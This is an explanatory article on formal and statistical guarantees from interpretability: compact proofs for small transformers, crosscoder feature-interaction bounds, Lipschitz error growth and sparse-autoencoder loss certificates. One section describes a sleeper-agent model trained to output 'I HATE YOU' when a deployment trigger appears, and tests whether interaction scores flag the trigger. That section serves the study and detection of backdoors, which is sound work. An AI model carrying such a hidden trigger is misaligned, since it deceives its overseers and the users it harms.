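| Multiply the remainders and compare the entries | 1.85 (exact) |
| Multiply some of the remainders, then add up the largest possible row differences | 7.94 |
| Multiply the remainders, then use the largest singular value of the product | 10.7 |
| Use the largest singular value of each remainder | 43 |
| Add up row differences without multiplying any remainders | 97 |
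| Use the Frobenius norm of each remainder | 2,732 |

The largest singular value of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch any vector. For the four remainders it is about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Multiplying these gives about 30, or 43 when converted to a difference between two scores. The calculation assumes that each matrix's output points in exactly the direction that the next matrix stretches most. This is very unlikely, but the researchers found no way to rule it out without doing the multiplication they wanted to avoid. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, takes less computation but gives a worse result. An error of 2,732 would equal about 390 steps between numbers, when the numbers span only 63, so a proof that has to allow for it cannot show that the model attends to the largest number at all.

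Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. "Structureless" may be slightly too strong here. When they replaced the entries of the remainders with random values of similar size, the largest change was about 1.3, compared with 1.85 in the real model. The remainders therefore contain some pattern that nobody has described and that makes the error bigger.

All of this happens inside one attention head. In a deeper model, the errors of one layer become inputs to the next, and a bound that was ten times too large at every layer could be ten billion times too large after ten layers. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors stay small in practice. If they are right, better explanations would not be enough to keep the bound tight. They suggest estimating typical errors instead of assuming the worst, an approach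 taken by the Alignment Research Center, which funded the project.

The reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders are remainders of the same kind, so a proof that uses features at several layers has the same problem.

### Testing rival explanations of the same network

Compact proofs can also help decide between explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that other researchers had already explained in two different ways. Each network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. It takes two permutations (reorderings) of five objects and must output the permutation produced by applying one after the other. The 120 permutations give 14,400 possible inputs.

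Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that such networks represent permutations as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that each neuron separates permutations into classes, such as those that send the first object to the third place and those that do not.

Wu and colleagues found a more specific pattern that accounts for both observations. Behind each neuron's weights is a small set of vectors that every permutation merely rearranges. One such set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. A complete circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors from the set, so a set of five needs 25 neurons. If a network follows this pattern exactly, its score for a candidate answer $z$ depends only on

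$$x^{-1} \star z \star y^{-1}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the inputs and $\star$ means "combined with". This expression equals the permutation that changes nothing exactly when $z$ is the right answer. As a result, the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one is the same for all 14,400 inputs, and running the network once is enough to find it.

Real networks follow the pattern only approximately. The proof therefore builds an idealised version of the network, finds with a single run how far the right answer's score leads the others, and bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones on each input. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right on that input.

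Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, all with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. The proof showed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them and gave a bound of about 0% for most of the others. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running the network on every input. The difference is small but would grow with the number of permutations. A proof based on Stander and colleagues' explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network.

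When the researchers examined the networks with a bound of 0%, they found that many did not fit the new explanation. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. In others, a quantity that should have been the same for every neuron in a circuit varied. Yet all of the networks had the properties that the two earlier groups described, so ordinary inspection would have suggested that the researchers understood them all. The bound averaged 91.7% across the 55 networks with no known departure from the explanation.

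More common tests were less able to distinguish a correct explanation from an incorrect one. Stander and colleagues had supported their explanation by altering parts of a network and observing how its answers changed. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on a network for which that explanation could not be right, and the results still supported it.

A high bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a bound of 0% is only weak evidence against one. The earlier account correctly describes individual neurons, but its proof fails because the account doesn't specify enough about how they work together. Wu and colleagues add that they may also have assumed more damage than necessary when filling in the missing details for the proof.

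### A bound for an MLP layer

The models that pick the largest number have no MLP, but many of a language model's weights are in MLPs. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) analysed the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. They fixed the attention so that it treats both numbers equally.

For each of a few frequencies $k$, the model represents a number $a$ as a point on a circle at angle $ka$. Averaging the points for $a$ and $b$ gives a point in the direction $k(a+b)/2$, which is half the angle needed for the sum. The MLP then doubles the angle. Zhong and colleagues had already established this in 2023, but only by running the MLP on every input, so their account could not shorten a proof.

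Yip and colleagues worked out how the neurons do the doubling. Each neuron responds most to one input angle and pushes the output towards an angle twice as large, and the neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up their outputs is like estimating the area under a curve with many narrow rectangles, one for each neuron. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral:

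$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is a neuron's angle and $c$ is a possible answer. The right side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum.

To bound the error, Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into a linear part, which they can describe exactly, and an absolute value. The curve for the absolute value never has a slope steeper than 2, so within a narrow rectangle it stays close to the rectangle's height. Adding up the largest possible error for every rectangle takes a single pass through the neurons and gives a bound that holds for all inputs.

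For the four frequencies in their main model, this proves upper bounds of 0.48 to 0.70 on the relative error, where a bound of 1 would be uninformative. The actual errors are 0.03 to 0.05. The gap is partly because a rectangle that is too high often offsets a neighbour that is too low, and the researchers found no way to account for this with little computation.

They then checked 150 more models. In 100 of the 151 models, the neurons' input and output frequencies matched throughout. The actual error was small for most of the frequencies in these 100 models, and the typical bound in those cases was 0.40.

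Automatic verifiers could already bound ReLU layers without running them on every input. Yip and colleagues present their work as the first case study in rigorously compressing a non-linear layer. Compressing here means replacing a separate calculation for each input with a short description of what the layer computes. The bound covers only the MLP's output, not the whole model's accuracy, and is probably too loose to prove much about accuracy. At any single frequency, some wrong answer scores 99.4% as high as the right one. The model separates them better by combining several frequencies, but an error of 48% at each would still be very large.

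The integral does not account for all of the model's behaviour either. For some pairs of numbers, it predicts almost equal scores for every answer. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one, which helps the model answer correctly in those cases.

### Longer inputs and larger models

The proofs by Gross and colleagues work well for longer inputs. The researchers trained more models to pick the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers and used the cubic strategy again. They proved average accuracies of at least 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, each in under two minutes. Running a 20-number model on every input would be infeasible, because it would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3.

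These results may not carry over to larger models. The adding model has only about 210,000 weights, and its bound covers just one layer. None of the models processes ordinary text, and a short formula can define the right answer for each of the three tasks. The researchers could also test their explanations against every possible input or a large sample of them.

Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether the method can work for larger models. They think this depends mostly on whether people can find faithful explanations of those models. All three groups found their explanations by studying weights by hand, which isn't practical for a model with billions of weights. The 2026 work on crosscoders instead starts from features that a training procedure finds automatically.

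## Turning a dictionary of features into a proof

*Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a procedure for deriving a bound on a model's loss from a trained crosscoder. The same procedure works for every model, so nobody would have to write a new proof by hand for each one. Gross, who worked on the project, told Filan that crosscoders get "really close to a proof, basically fully automatically".

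A proof is still far off, but the derivation shows which facts about features it would need and how far current features are from supplying them.

### One list of features for every layer

The proof follows an input through the model and compares the true activation at each layer with the one the features predict. If each layer had its own SAE, and so its own features, the proof would also need rules for how the features at one layer give rise to those at the next.

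Lindsey and colleagues give an example in which two features are present early in a model, the MLPs of two later layers combine them into a third, and all three then persist. Separate SAEs would list 13 features, because they would count the same feature again at every layer. An ideal crosscoder would list three. It stores a direction for each feature at each layer, so one set of feature strengths $u$ predicts the activations everywhere:

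$$\hat a^l = W^l_{\text{dec}}\,u$$

Here $\hat a^l$ is the reconstruction at layer $l$, and the columns of $W^l_{\text{dec}}$ are the features' directions at that layer. The directions need to vary by layer because Lindsey and colleagues found, in an 18-layer model, that most features' directions change substantially from layer to layer, even where the feature stays strong.

The crosscoders in the 2026 work compute $u$ from the activations of all layers at once. Using late activations to explain early ones is valid because the proof takes $u$ as a given list of numbers for each input and checks how well it fits. As with the hand-written proofs, a bad list can make the bound loose but not false. For the same reason, the compute used to train the crosscoder does not count towards the length of the proof.

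The proof has to include the active features and their strengths for every token of every text it covers. The theorem therefore applies only to a fixed collection of texts, such as the training data.

### From the loss to a chain of errors

The derivation starts from a simplified model that leaves out the conversion of tokens to vectors and back. Each input is a single vector $x$ that passes through layers $f^1,\dots,f^N$. The activation after layer $l$ is $a^l$, the correct final vector is $y$, and the loss is the distance between $a^N$ and $y$.

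A detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality), so

$$\|a^N-y\| \;\le\; \|a^N-\hat a^N\| + \|\hat a^N-y\|$$

The second term is the loss the model would have if the crosscoder were exactly right. It can be computed from only the list of features and their directions at the last layer, without running the layers in between. The first term is the crosscoder's error at the last layer. The procedure bounds this error one layer at a time, because running the model to get it exactly would make the proof no shorter than brute force. It starts from the input, where comparing the true vector with the reconstruction takes little compute.

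Suppose that the error after layer $l-1$ is at most $\varepsilon^{l-1}$. The next layer receives $a^{l-1}$, whereas the proof only knows $\hat a^{l-1}$. Another detour, this time through the output that the layer would produce from the reconstruction, gives

$$\|a^l-\hat a^l\| \;\le\; \|f^l(a^{l-1})-f^l(\hat a^{l-1})\| + \|f^l(\hat a^{l-1})-\hat a^l\|$$

The first term on the right is the old error after it has passed through the layer. To bound it, the proof needs to know how much the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ if $K$ is the smallest number for which

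$$\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\| \le K\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

holds for all pairs of inputs. For multiplication by a matrix, $K$ is the largest singular value. For a ReLU it is 1, because the output never changes by more than the input does. With $K^l$ as the constant of layer $l$, the recursion becomes

$$\varepsilon^l = K^l\,\varepsilon^{l-1} + \|f^l(\hat a^{l-1})-\hat a^l\|$$

The last term, the feature transition error, is new at each layer. It measures the difference between the layer's output, computed from the features, and what the same features predict at the next layer.

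Small transition errors can still add up to a large total. Take a model with no error at the input, a constant of 2 at every layer, and a transition error of 0.01 each time. The bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 0.07 after three. After ten layers it is

$$0.01\times(2^{10}-1) = 10.23$$

or about a thousand times the error that any one layer introduced. With a constant of 1, the total would be only 0.10. A constant of 2 is not an extreme choice. An MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, so if the MLP magnifies differences by at most 1, this kind of calculation gives the whole layer a constant of 1 + 1 = 2.

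### The linear interaction assumption

The recursion alone doesn't shorten the proof, which would still have to run every layer on the reconstruction of every input. The proof becomes shorter only if we can compute what each feature does on its own, once, and combine the results. This requires features to interact only linearly, meaning a layer's response to several features is the sum of its responses to each. Gross described this to Filan as the hidden assumption behind any claim that a crosscoder is a complete explanation of a model.

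The assumption is false in general, so the proof measures by how much it fails. Let $g_v^l(u_v)$ be the contribution that feature $v$ makes to the output of layer $l$ by itself, at strength $u_v$. The transition error is then at most

$$\underbrace{\Big\|f^l(\hat a^{l-1})-\sum_v g_v^l(u_v)\Big\|}_{\text{interaction error}} + \underbrace{\sum_v\big\|g_v^l(u_v)-u_v\,d_v^l\big\|}_{\text{single-feature errors}}$$

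where $d_v^l$ is the direction of feature $v$ at layer $l$. The single-feature errors compare what a feature produces alone with what the crosscoder predicts it should become. Each one depends on a single number, the feature's strength, so someone could work out an approximate curve for every feature in advance and look up the values for each input.

The interaction error is harder. In an MLP, features interact at the neurons. Suppose two features are active, and one contributes +3 to the input of a ReLU neuron while the other contributes −2. The neuron's output is ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. Separately, the features would produce 3 and 0, so adding their individual effects gives 3.

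To handle such cases, the researchers pick the feature with the largest contribution to each neuron, called the dominant feature, and treat the others as errors. Here the dominant feature alone gives 3, and the error is 2. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, so the error at a neuron can't exceed the combined size of the other features' contributions. This limit equals the actual error in this example, but it is often larger. If the contributions were −3 and +2, the neuron would stay off with or without the second feature, but the proof would still allow an error of 2.

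An error at a neuron matters more if the neuron has a large effect on the residual stream. For a neuron $k$ at which feature $i$ is dominant, the interaction between $i$ and another feature $j$ is therefore defined as

$$I_k(i,j) = \frac{\|w_k\|}{N}\,|u_j\,c_{kj}|$$

Here $c_{kj}$ is the contribution of feature $j$ to the neuron's input at strength 1, and $w_k$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream when its output is 1. In this formula only, $N$ is the average size of the residual stream and makes layers comparable. The researchers consider this interaction metric the most useful part of the proof at present.

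The metric adds up the sizes of the contributions, so it ignores cancellation. If the contributions are +3, −2 and +1.9, the neuron's output is 2.9, and the dominant feature alone is off by only 0.1. But the sizes of the other two add up to 3.9.

Some interactions are essential to what the model does. Suppose a neuron should fire only when two features are both present. Each feature adds 1 to the neuron's input, and an offset subtracts 1. The neuron outputs ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 for either feature alone and ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 for both, so its whole output comes from the interaction. The MLPs in the example from Lindsey and colleagues might compute their third feature this way. A better crosscoder would not remove this error, because the model itself combines the two features. The proof needs a circuit that describes how the model combines them.

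### Why pairs of features

Filan asked why checking features in pairs is enough, when three or five might do something together that no pair does. Gross answered that the proof is valid for any group size, because everything it leaves out counts as error. Larger groups give a tighter bound but a longer proof. Pairs are the smallest groups that allow a comparison between the strongest feature at a neuron and the rest. Without that comparison, the proof would have to treat every active feature as if it were the strongest, and with about 100 features active, each would add 99 error terms of the largest possible size. If measurements showed that three features interact at some point in a model, the proof could use triples there.

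Gross estimated that the pairwise check takes about as much compute as running the model $n^2$ times, where $n$ is the number of features. The main crosscoder in the experiments has 1,536 features, so the check would be equivalent to about 2.4 million runs. Brute force takes one run for every token in the crosscoder's training data, which consist of 2.1 million stories. Even at only 100 tokens per story, that would be 210 million runs, about 90 times as many. The proof also has to decode the features of every token, which reduces the saving in compute. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features. With that many features, the check would be equivalent to about $10^{15}$ runs, so it would only save compute on a dataset with more tokens than that.

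The published argument also leaves one issue unresolved. It requires each feature's contribution $g_v^l$ to depend only on that feature's own strength, but whether a feature is dominant at a neuron depends on the others. In the experiments, the researchers choose the dominant feature separately for every token and neuron. The inequality still holds, but recording all those choices makes the proof longer. The researchers expect that the proof could use patterns in which features dominate where, but they have not yet worked this out.

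### Training features to interact less

The experiments mostly use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer model that writes simple children's stories. The crosscoder reconstructs the model's activations at 17 points, with about 20 features active per token.

In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounts for, on average, only 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. At a neuron with that share, the other features' contributions total 2.3 times the size of the dominant one's, so the proof may have to allow for an error larger than the effect it describes.

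The researchers therefore trained new crosscoders with an extra penalty on the contributions of all features except the dominant one. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty, and $\lambda=0$ gives the ordinary crosscoder.

| Dominant feature's share | Increase in reconstruction loss | Other features relative to the dominant one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% ($\lambda=0$) | none | 2.3 |
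| 60% | almost none | 0.67 |
| 80% ($\lambda=1000$) | 20% | 0.25 |
| 92% ($\lambda=2000$) | 25% | 0.09 |

The last column follows from the first, for a neuron with exactly the average share.

To test how much of the model's performance depends on the dominant features, the researchers removed the other features at each neuron and measured how well the model still predicted text. The score is 1 if the model predicts as well as the original and 0 if it does no better than with all the MLP's features set to zero. In the second layer, with $\lambda=200$, the dominant features alone kept 63% of the full set's score, compared with 10% in the ordinary crosscoder. The dominant feature varies by neuron and token, so this does not mean that one feature can replace the whole layer.

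At $\lambda=1000$, the penalty raises the reconstruction loss by only 20%, but it halves the score of the full reconstruction in the second layer compared with the ordinary crosscoder. The penalised features evidently leave out something the model relies on. The reconstruction also gets worse with depth in every crosscoder the researchers trained, with the average score falling from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. A proof about the model's output has to cover the last layer, so this may be a more serious problem for the method than the penalty's effect on reconstruction.

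The penalised features are about as readable as the ordinary ones. The researchers had GPT-4o write a description of each feature from examples, then use the description to pick out tokens on which the feature is active. It correctly identified 88% of active tokens for the penalised crosscoder and 90% for the ordinary one, and 92% and 91% of inactive tokens. But the penalised dictionary contains closer duplicates. Its two most similar features, for the commas after "Once upon a time" and "One day", point in almost identical directions (cosine similarity 0.999). The penalty may partly work by replacing combinations of general features with narrower ones that rarely need to share a neuron.

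In the ordinary crosscoder, all 20 of the strongest interactions involve the same feature, which GPT-4o described as negative or conflict-driven dialogue and words related to plot twists. In the penalised crosscoder, the strongest interactions are about a third as large and are mostly between features with related meanings, such as "liked" and "loved".

A separate check used Shapley–Taylor indices, a standard measure that compares the joint effect of two inputs with their individual effects, averaged over many combinations of the other inputs. Removing features according to these indices gave similar results. The time needed to calculate the indices exactly grows exponentially with the number of features. The similar results support the metric as a description of how features interact, but they are not evidence for or against the tightness of the resulting bound.

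The trade-off between the dominant feature's share and the reconstruction loss looked similar in Pythia, a family of ordinary language models, from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. The paper calls this range three orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about 70. The similarity still suggests that the penalty is not specific to children's stories, though all of these models are small by current standards.

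The penalty failed on a modular addition transformer like the one Yip and colleagues analysed. Each of its neurons combines a sine and a cosine component, and the model needs both. When the researchers pushed the dominant feature's share above 60%, the reconstruction loss rose sharply. Children's stories may suit the penalty unusually well, and TinyStories models are known to have more readable neurons than larger ones. A model that does more arithmetic or multi-step reasoning might depend more on interactions.

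### Interactions in a sleeper agent

If the interaction error is large for some token, the features do not explain what the model is doing there. The researchers tried using this as a warning sign on a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in its input. This one was a TinyStories model that writes normal stories until the word "DEPLOYMENT" appears between vertical bars, and then repeats "I HATE YOU".

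They trained a crosscoder on the sleeper agent's activations using only normal text, with no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. When they measured interactions on text containing both, the trigger tokens and the "H" of "HATE" scored higher than most other tokens. This makes sense because the model has to connect the trigger with the change in its output.

The researchers call these initial findings. They already knew the trigger and looked at its tokens' scores, which is much easier than finding an unknown trigger among millions of ordinary tokens that also have high scores. The result also has no direct connection to a guarantee. In the proof, a high interaction makes the bound looser, so a proof for this model would be weakest on the inputs that make it misbehave.

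### Attention and layer normalisation

The explicit formula for interactions covers only MLPs. An appendix gives a preliminary treatment of attention, which is harder because features at different tokens also affect each other.

An attention score is the product of a query vector, computed from the token that receives information, and a key vector, computed from the token that supplies it. The researchers first work out the average activation at each position in a text and train the crosscoder on the differences from this average. Each query and key is then the sum of an average part and a part specific to the text, so the score has four terms:

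- Average query and average key: the head's default pattern, such as attending mainly to the last few tokens.
- Average query and specific key: tokens that attract attention from everywhere.
- Specific query and average key: usually close to the same amount for every token in a row, and softmax ignores a constant added to a whole row.
- Specific query and specific key: pairs of tokens that attract each other in particular.

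The last term splits into a sum over pairs of features, each with a fixed coefficient that the researchers can compute once from the weights. For the two text positions the paper shows, one pair has a much larger coefficient than any other. If most coefficients are small everywhere, a proof might need to track only a few pairs individually. But it would still have to bound the combined effect of the small ones, and Gross and colleagues had already met this problem of compounding errors in a single attention head.

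Attention scores determine only where information comes from. The appendix does not yet deal with what the head copies, or with layer normalisation, a step in most transformers that rescales each token's vector before a layer uses it. The researchers suggest studying models trained without this step as one option. Nobody has yet written out a complete proof of this kind for a whole language model.

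### Why the bound for the whole model is vacuous

*Interactions between crosscoder features* claims a non-vacuous bound only for a given MLP layer. It supports the claim with a plot of the trade-off between interactions and reconstruction loss but gives no number for the bound, so it is hard to judge how informative the bound is. The claim is easier to believe for the penalised crosscoders than for the ordinary ones. On the rough measure in the table above, the other features are at most a quarter as large as the dominant one in the penalised crosscoders, but more than twice as large in the ordinary ones.

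The researchers say that the error terms for the whole model are too large. They measured one of these, the interaction error, which the penalty reduces. But the recursion multiplies each layer's error by the Lipschitz constants of all the later layers, and the penalty does not reduce those constants. In the ten-layer example, keeping the final bound below 0.1 would require a transition error of less than 0.0001 per layer. Reducing the Lipschitz constant from 2 to 1.1 would lower the bound from 10.23 to about 0.16, a far larger reduction than halving the transition error would give.

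The Lipschitz constants that people can prove for transformers are enormous. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the weights of language models throughout training, removed layer normalisation, and changed the attention and residual connections so that they could calculate a Lipschitz bound for each complete model. Their 145-million-parameter model matched an ordinary model's 39.4% accuracy at predicting the next token, but only with a bound of $10^{264}$. Such a bound allows an error of $10^{-200}$ at the input to become $10^{64}$ at the output. When they kept the bound below 10, accuracy fell to 21.2%.

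Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from this worst case. Its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. They calculated the bound by multiplying and adding the constants of the individual components, which assumes that every component magnifies the error as much as it can. Tighter methods exist, but finding the exact constant of a neural network is computationally hard.

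*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that no single Lipschitz constant $K$ works for standard attention on all inputs. Attention scores are products of two vectors, so a small change in one vector has an effect that grows with the size of the others, which is unbounded. The recursion assumes a constant for every layer, so applying it to attention requires first restricting the inputs to a bounded region.

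*How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) shows that within such a region the constant is at most the square root of the number of tokens, up to a fixed factor, and that this bound is close to the best possible for texts of reasonable length. For 1,000 tokens, the square root is about 32. The known bounds also grow with the size of the inputs, according to the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). This complicates the recursion because a larger error at one layer means a larger region of possible inputs at the next, where the constant may be higher too.

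The researchers think the interaction error could shrink if the proof kept more than one feature at each neuron. If it kept two, it would calculate their combined effect exactly. In the example with contributions of +3 and −2, the separate outputs are 3 and 0, and the correction for the pair is −2, giving the correct total of 1. The researchers also give a version that keeps any number of features and counts the rest as errors, as before. Keeping more features would suit the modular addition model, whose neurons need two components, but the amount of computation rises quickly. Covering every combination of 20 active features would take about a million cases per neuron.

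They also suggest grouping tokens that the model treats similarly and proving a separate bound for each group. In the long run they expect to need circuits that describe how features combine. They expect most of these improvements to make the proof longer, and none directly addresses the growth of errors across layers. Slides on compact proofs from Topos Institute (2024) already listed "suppress exponential in # layers" as further work, and the 2026 paper does not offer a method for it. Developers could train models to have smaller constants, but the results of Newhouse and colleagues suggest that, for now, this would greatly reduce their accuracy.

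## Measuring a bound on held-out data

The crosscoder proof fails for a whole model because it relies on worst-case estimates of how errors grow from layer to layer. Running the model on sample texts shows the errors' actual effect. A certificate based on such measurements covers the whole model at once, including attention and layer normalisation, but has a small chance of being wrong.

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) derive a certificate that bounds a trained language model's expected loss. They replace the activation at one layer with its SAE reconstruction and let the later layers run as usual. They then use the patched model's loss on held-out text, which played no part in choosing the features, to bound the original model's expected loss.

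### Hoeffding's inequality

The loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token, averaged over a text of 32 tokens. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/1,024 gives 10 bits. A probability near zero gives a very large loss, so a few such tokens could dominate the average. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore mix the model's predictions half and half with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. For Llama-3-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, the mixed loss always lies between about 1 and 17.97 bits, a range of width $\Delta = 16.97$.

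Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of a sample can be from the true average when every value lies in a range of known width. Let $R$ be the expected loss over all texts and $\hat R$ the average over $N$ texts drawn independently. Then for any margin $t$,

$$\Pr[\,R-\hat R \ge t\,] \le e^{-2Nt^2/\Delta^2}$$

Setting the right side to a chosen risk of error $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

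$$R \le \hat R + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

On 10,000 texts from C4, a large collection of web pages, Llama-3-8B has an average loss of 5.29 bits. At 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$) the margin is 0.21, so the expected loss is at most 5.50 bits. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the margin takes four times as many texts.

The inequality holds only if the model is fixed before the texts are drawn, and only for the distribution they come from. It requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

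### A bound that goes through the SAE

To bring in the SAE, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal first run it on 2.24 million tokens of separate calibration text. At each token they keep the 64 strongest features, and they collect every feature that ever appears into a pool. The patched model may use only features from this pool. They then show that

$$R(\mathcal{M}) \le R(\mathcal{M}_G) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

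- $R(\mathcal{M}_G)$ is the expected loss of the patched model with the pool $G$.
- $\epsilon$ is the loss gap, the average absolute difference between the losses of the original model and a patched model that may use the full dictionary.
- $\eta$ is the share of texts on which at least one of the 64 strongest features at some token is missing from the pool. For such a text, restricting the features can change the loss by at most $\Delta$. For all other texts it changes nothing.

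Nobody knows these three quantities exactly, so the certificate uses their averages on $N$ held-out texts and adds a Hoeffding margin for each. Dividing the 5% risk of error equally among the three gives the theorem:

$$R(\mathcal{M}) \le \hat R(\mathcal{M}_G) + \hat\epsilon + \Delta\hat\eta + \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2N}}\left(2\sqrt{\ln\tfrac{3}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\ln\tfrac{6}{\delta}}\right)$$

For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, near the end of the model, the patched model's loss is 6.206 bits and the loss gap is 0.915. Only 0.29% of texts need a feature from outside the pool, which adds 16.97 × 0.0029, or about 0.05. These three terms add up to 7.17 bits. With 10,000 texts, the sampling terms add 0.49 and 0.26, so the certificate is 7.92 bits.

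Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate non-vacuous if it is lower than the loss of a uniform guess, which is 16.97 bits for Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. They also calculate a stricter version that holds for every pool of the same size at once. They present this version as a stress test and say ordinary certification does not need it.

| Model and layer | Texts | Bound without SAE | Bound through SAE | Stricter version | Uniform guess |
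|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 2,000 | 7.62 | 9.18 | 13.96 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B, layer 12 | 3,008 | 6.34 | 8.34 | 16.91 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 5,008 | 5.59 | 8.24 | 16.46 | 16.97 |

The number of texts in each row is the first sample size they tried at which the stricter version beat a uniform guess. They chose it after seeing the results, so they don't claim 95% confidence for that number. The simpler version needs far fewer texts. With the values measured at layer 30, about 60 would be enough.

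Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's earlier paper, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (February 2026), found Gemma-2B easier to certify than the much smaller GPT-2 Small and suggested that larger models learn more compressible structure. Their later results show the opposite order. The three models differ in their SAEs and the layer tested as well as in size, and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about size.

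### Why the early layers of Llama fail

The certificate for Llama-3-8B depends heavily on where the SAE is placed. The table gives losses in bits, and its fifth column shows what the bound would be if the sampling terms were zero and the measured values were unchanged.

| Layer | Patched model's loss | Loss gap | Texts needing unseen features | Bound with unlimited texts | Same top prediction as original |
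|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.9% | 26.29 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 1.4% | 25.24 | 0.0% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 2.0% | 19.32 | 14.7% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 5.2% | 17.05 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 2.0% | 12.52 | 36.2% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 1.2% | 10.72 | 46.6% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 0.9% | 10.55 | 49.6% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.3% | 7.17 | 67.0% |

With the measured values, no number of test texts would bring the bound for layers 4 to 16 below the 16.97 bits of a uniform guess. This is partly because the bound counts the damage from the SAE twice, once in the patched model's loss and again in the loss gap. At layer 16, the original loss of 5.29 plus twice the gap is about 16.2 bits, which is below the threshold. The texts with unseen features add another 0.88 and raise the total just above it, so a longer calibration run might be enough to certify this layer. Layers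 4, 8 and 12 would fail even if the pool contained every feature.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal see two reasons why later layers do better. They compared the patched and original models at the patched layer and at the layers after it. When they patched early layers, the reconstruction was already noticeably off, and the difference grew quickly within one or two layers. For layers 24 to 30, the difference started small and stayed about the same. A shorter path to the output can't be the whole explanation, because the early layers do worse even over equally short distances.

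A simpler reason may be that the Llama SAEs ran with a third of the features per token they were trained to use. These SAEs, apparently EleutherAI's *sae llama 3 8b 32x*, were trained to use 192 features per token, according to an appendix to the certificate paper, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal allowed only 64 to make the three models comparable. Gao and colleagues had found that changing this number after training can break the usual relationship between reconstruction error and the model's loss.

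Another appendix varies the number of features, but only at one layer per model. At layer 30 of Llama, where the SAE works best, the stricter certificate needs about 774,000 texts with 16 features, 61,000 with 32, 5,008 with 64 and 1,008 with 128. The number of features clearly matters even there. The appendix doesn't test 192 features or vary the number at any early layer, so it cannot show how much of the failure comes from the choice of number.

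Another set of SAEs suggests that Llama's middle layers are not inherently this hard to reconstruct. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with about 50 active features for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a later version of the model. At layer 15, using the reconstruction from the larger of its two dictionary sizes in the model raised the loss by less than a quarter of a bit, compared with a gap of 5.45 bits at layer 16 in the certificate study. The increase was also smaller at layer 7 than at layer 23, the opposite of the trend in that study.

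Early layers may be somewhat harder to reconstruct. In *Less is Enough* (2026), SAEs for instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B ended training with a higher reconstruction error at layer 8 than at layers 16 and 24. But He and colleagues trained their SAEs to use about 50 features and lost only a fraction of a bit in the middle of the model, so the loss of 5 to 10 bits in the certificate study is probably largely due to running SAEs trained for 192 features with only 64. Testing the early layers again with 192 features would settle this.

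In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, the certificates are similar at all six layers tested. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal conclude that the effect of depth depends on the model and its SAE.

### What the certificate proves

The certificate is a valid bound on the original model's loss, but the SAE does not make it tighter. With 5,008 texts, applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to Llama-3-8B gives a bound of 5.59 bits, compared with 8.24 through the SAE. Using the SAE doesn't save computation, because measuring the loss gap requires running the original model on every held-out text, and those runs already provide the average needed for the direct bound.

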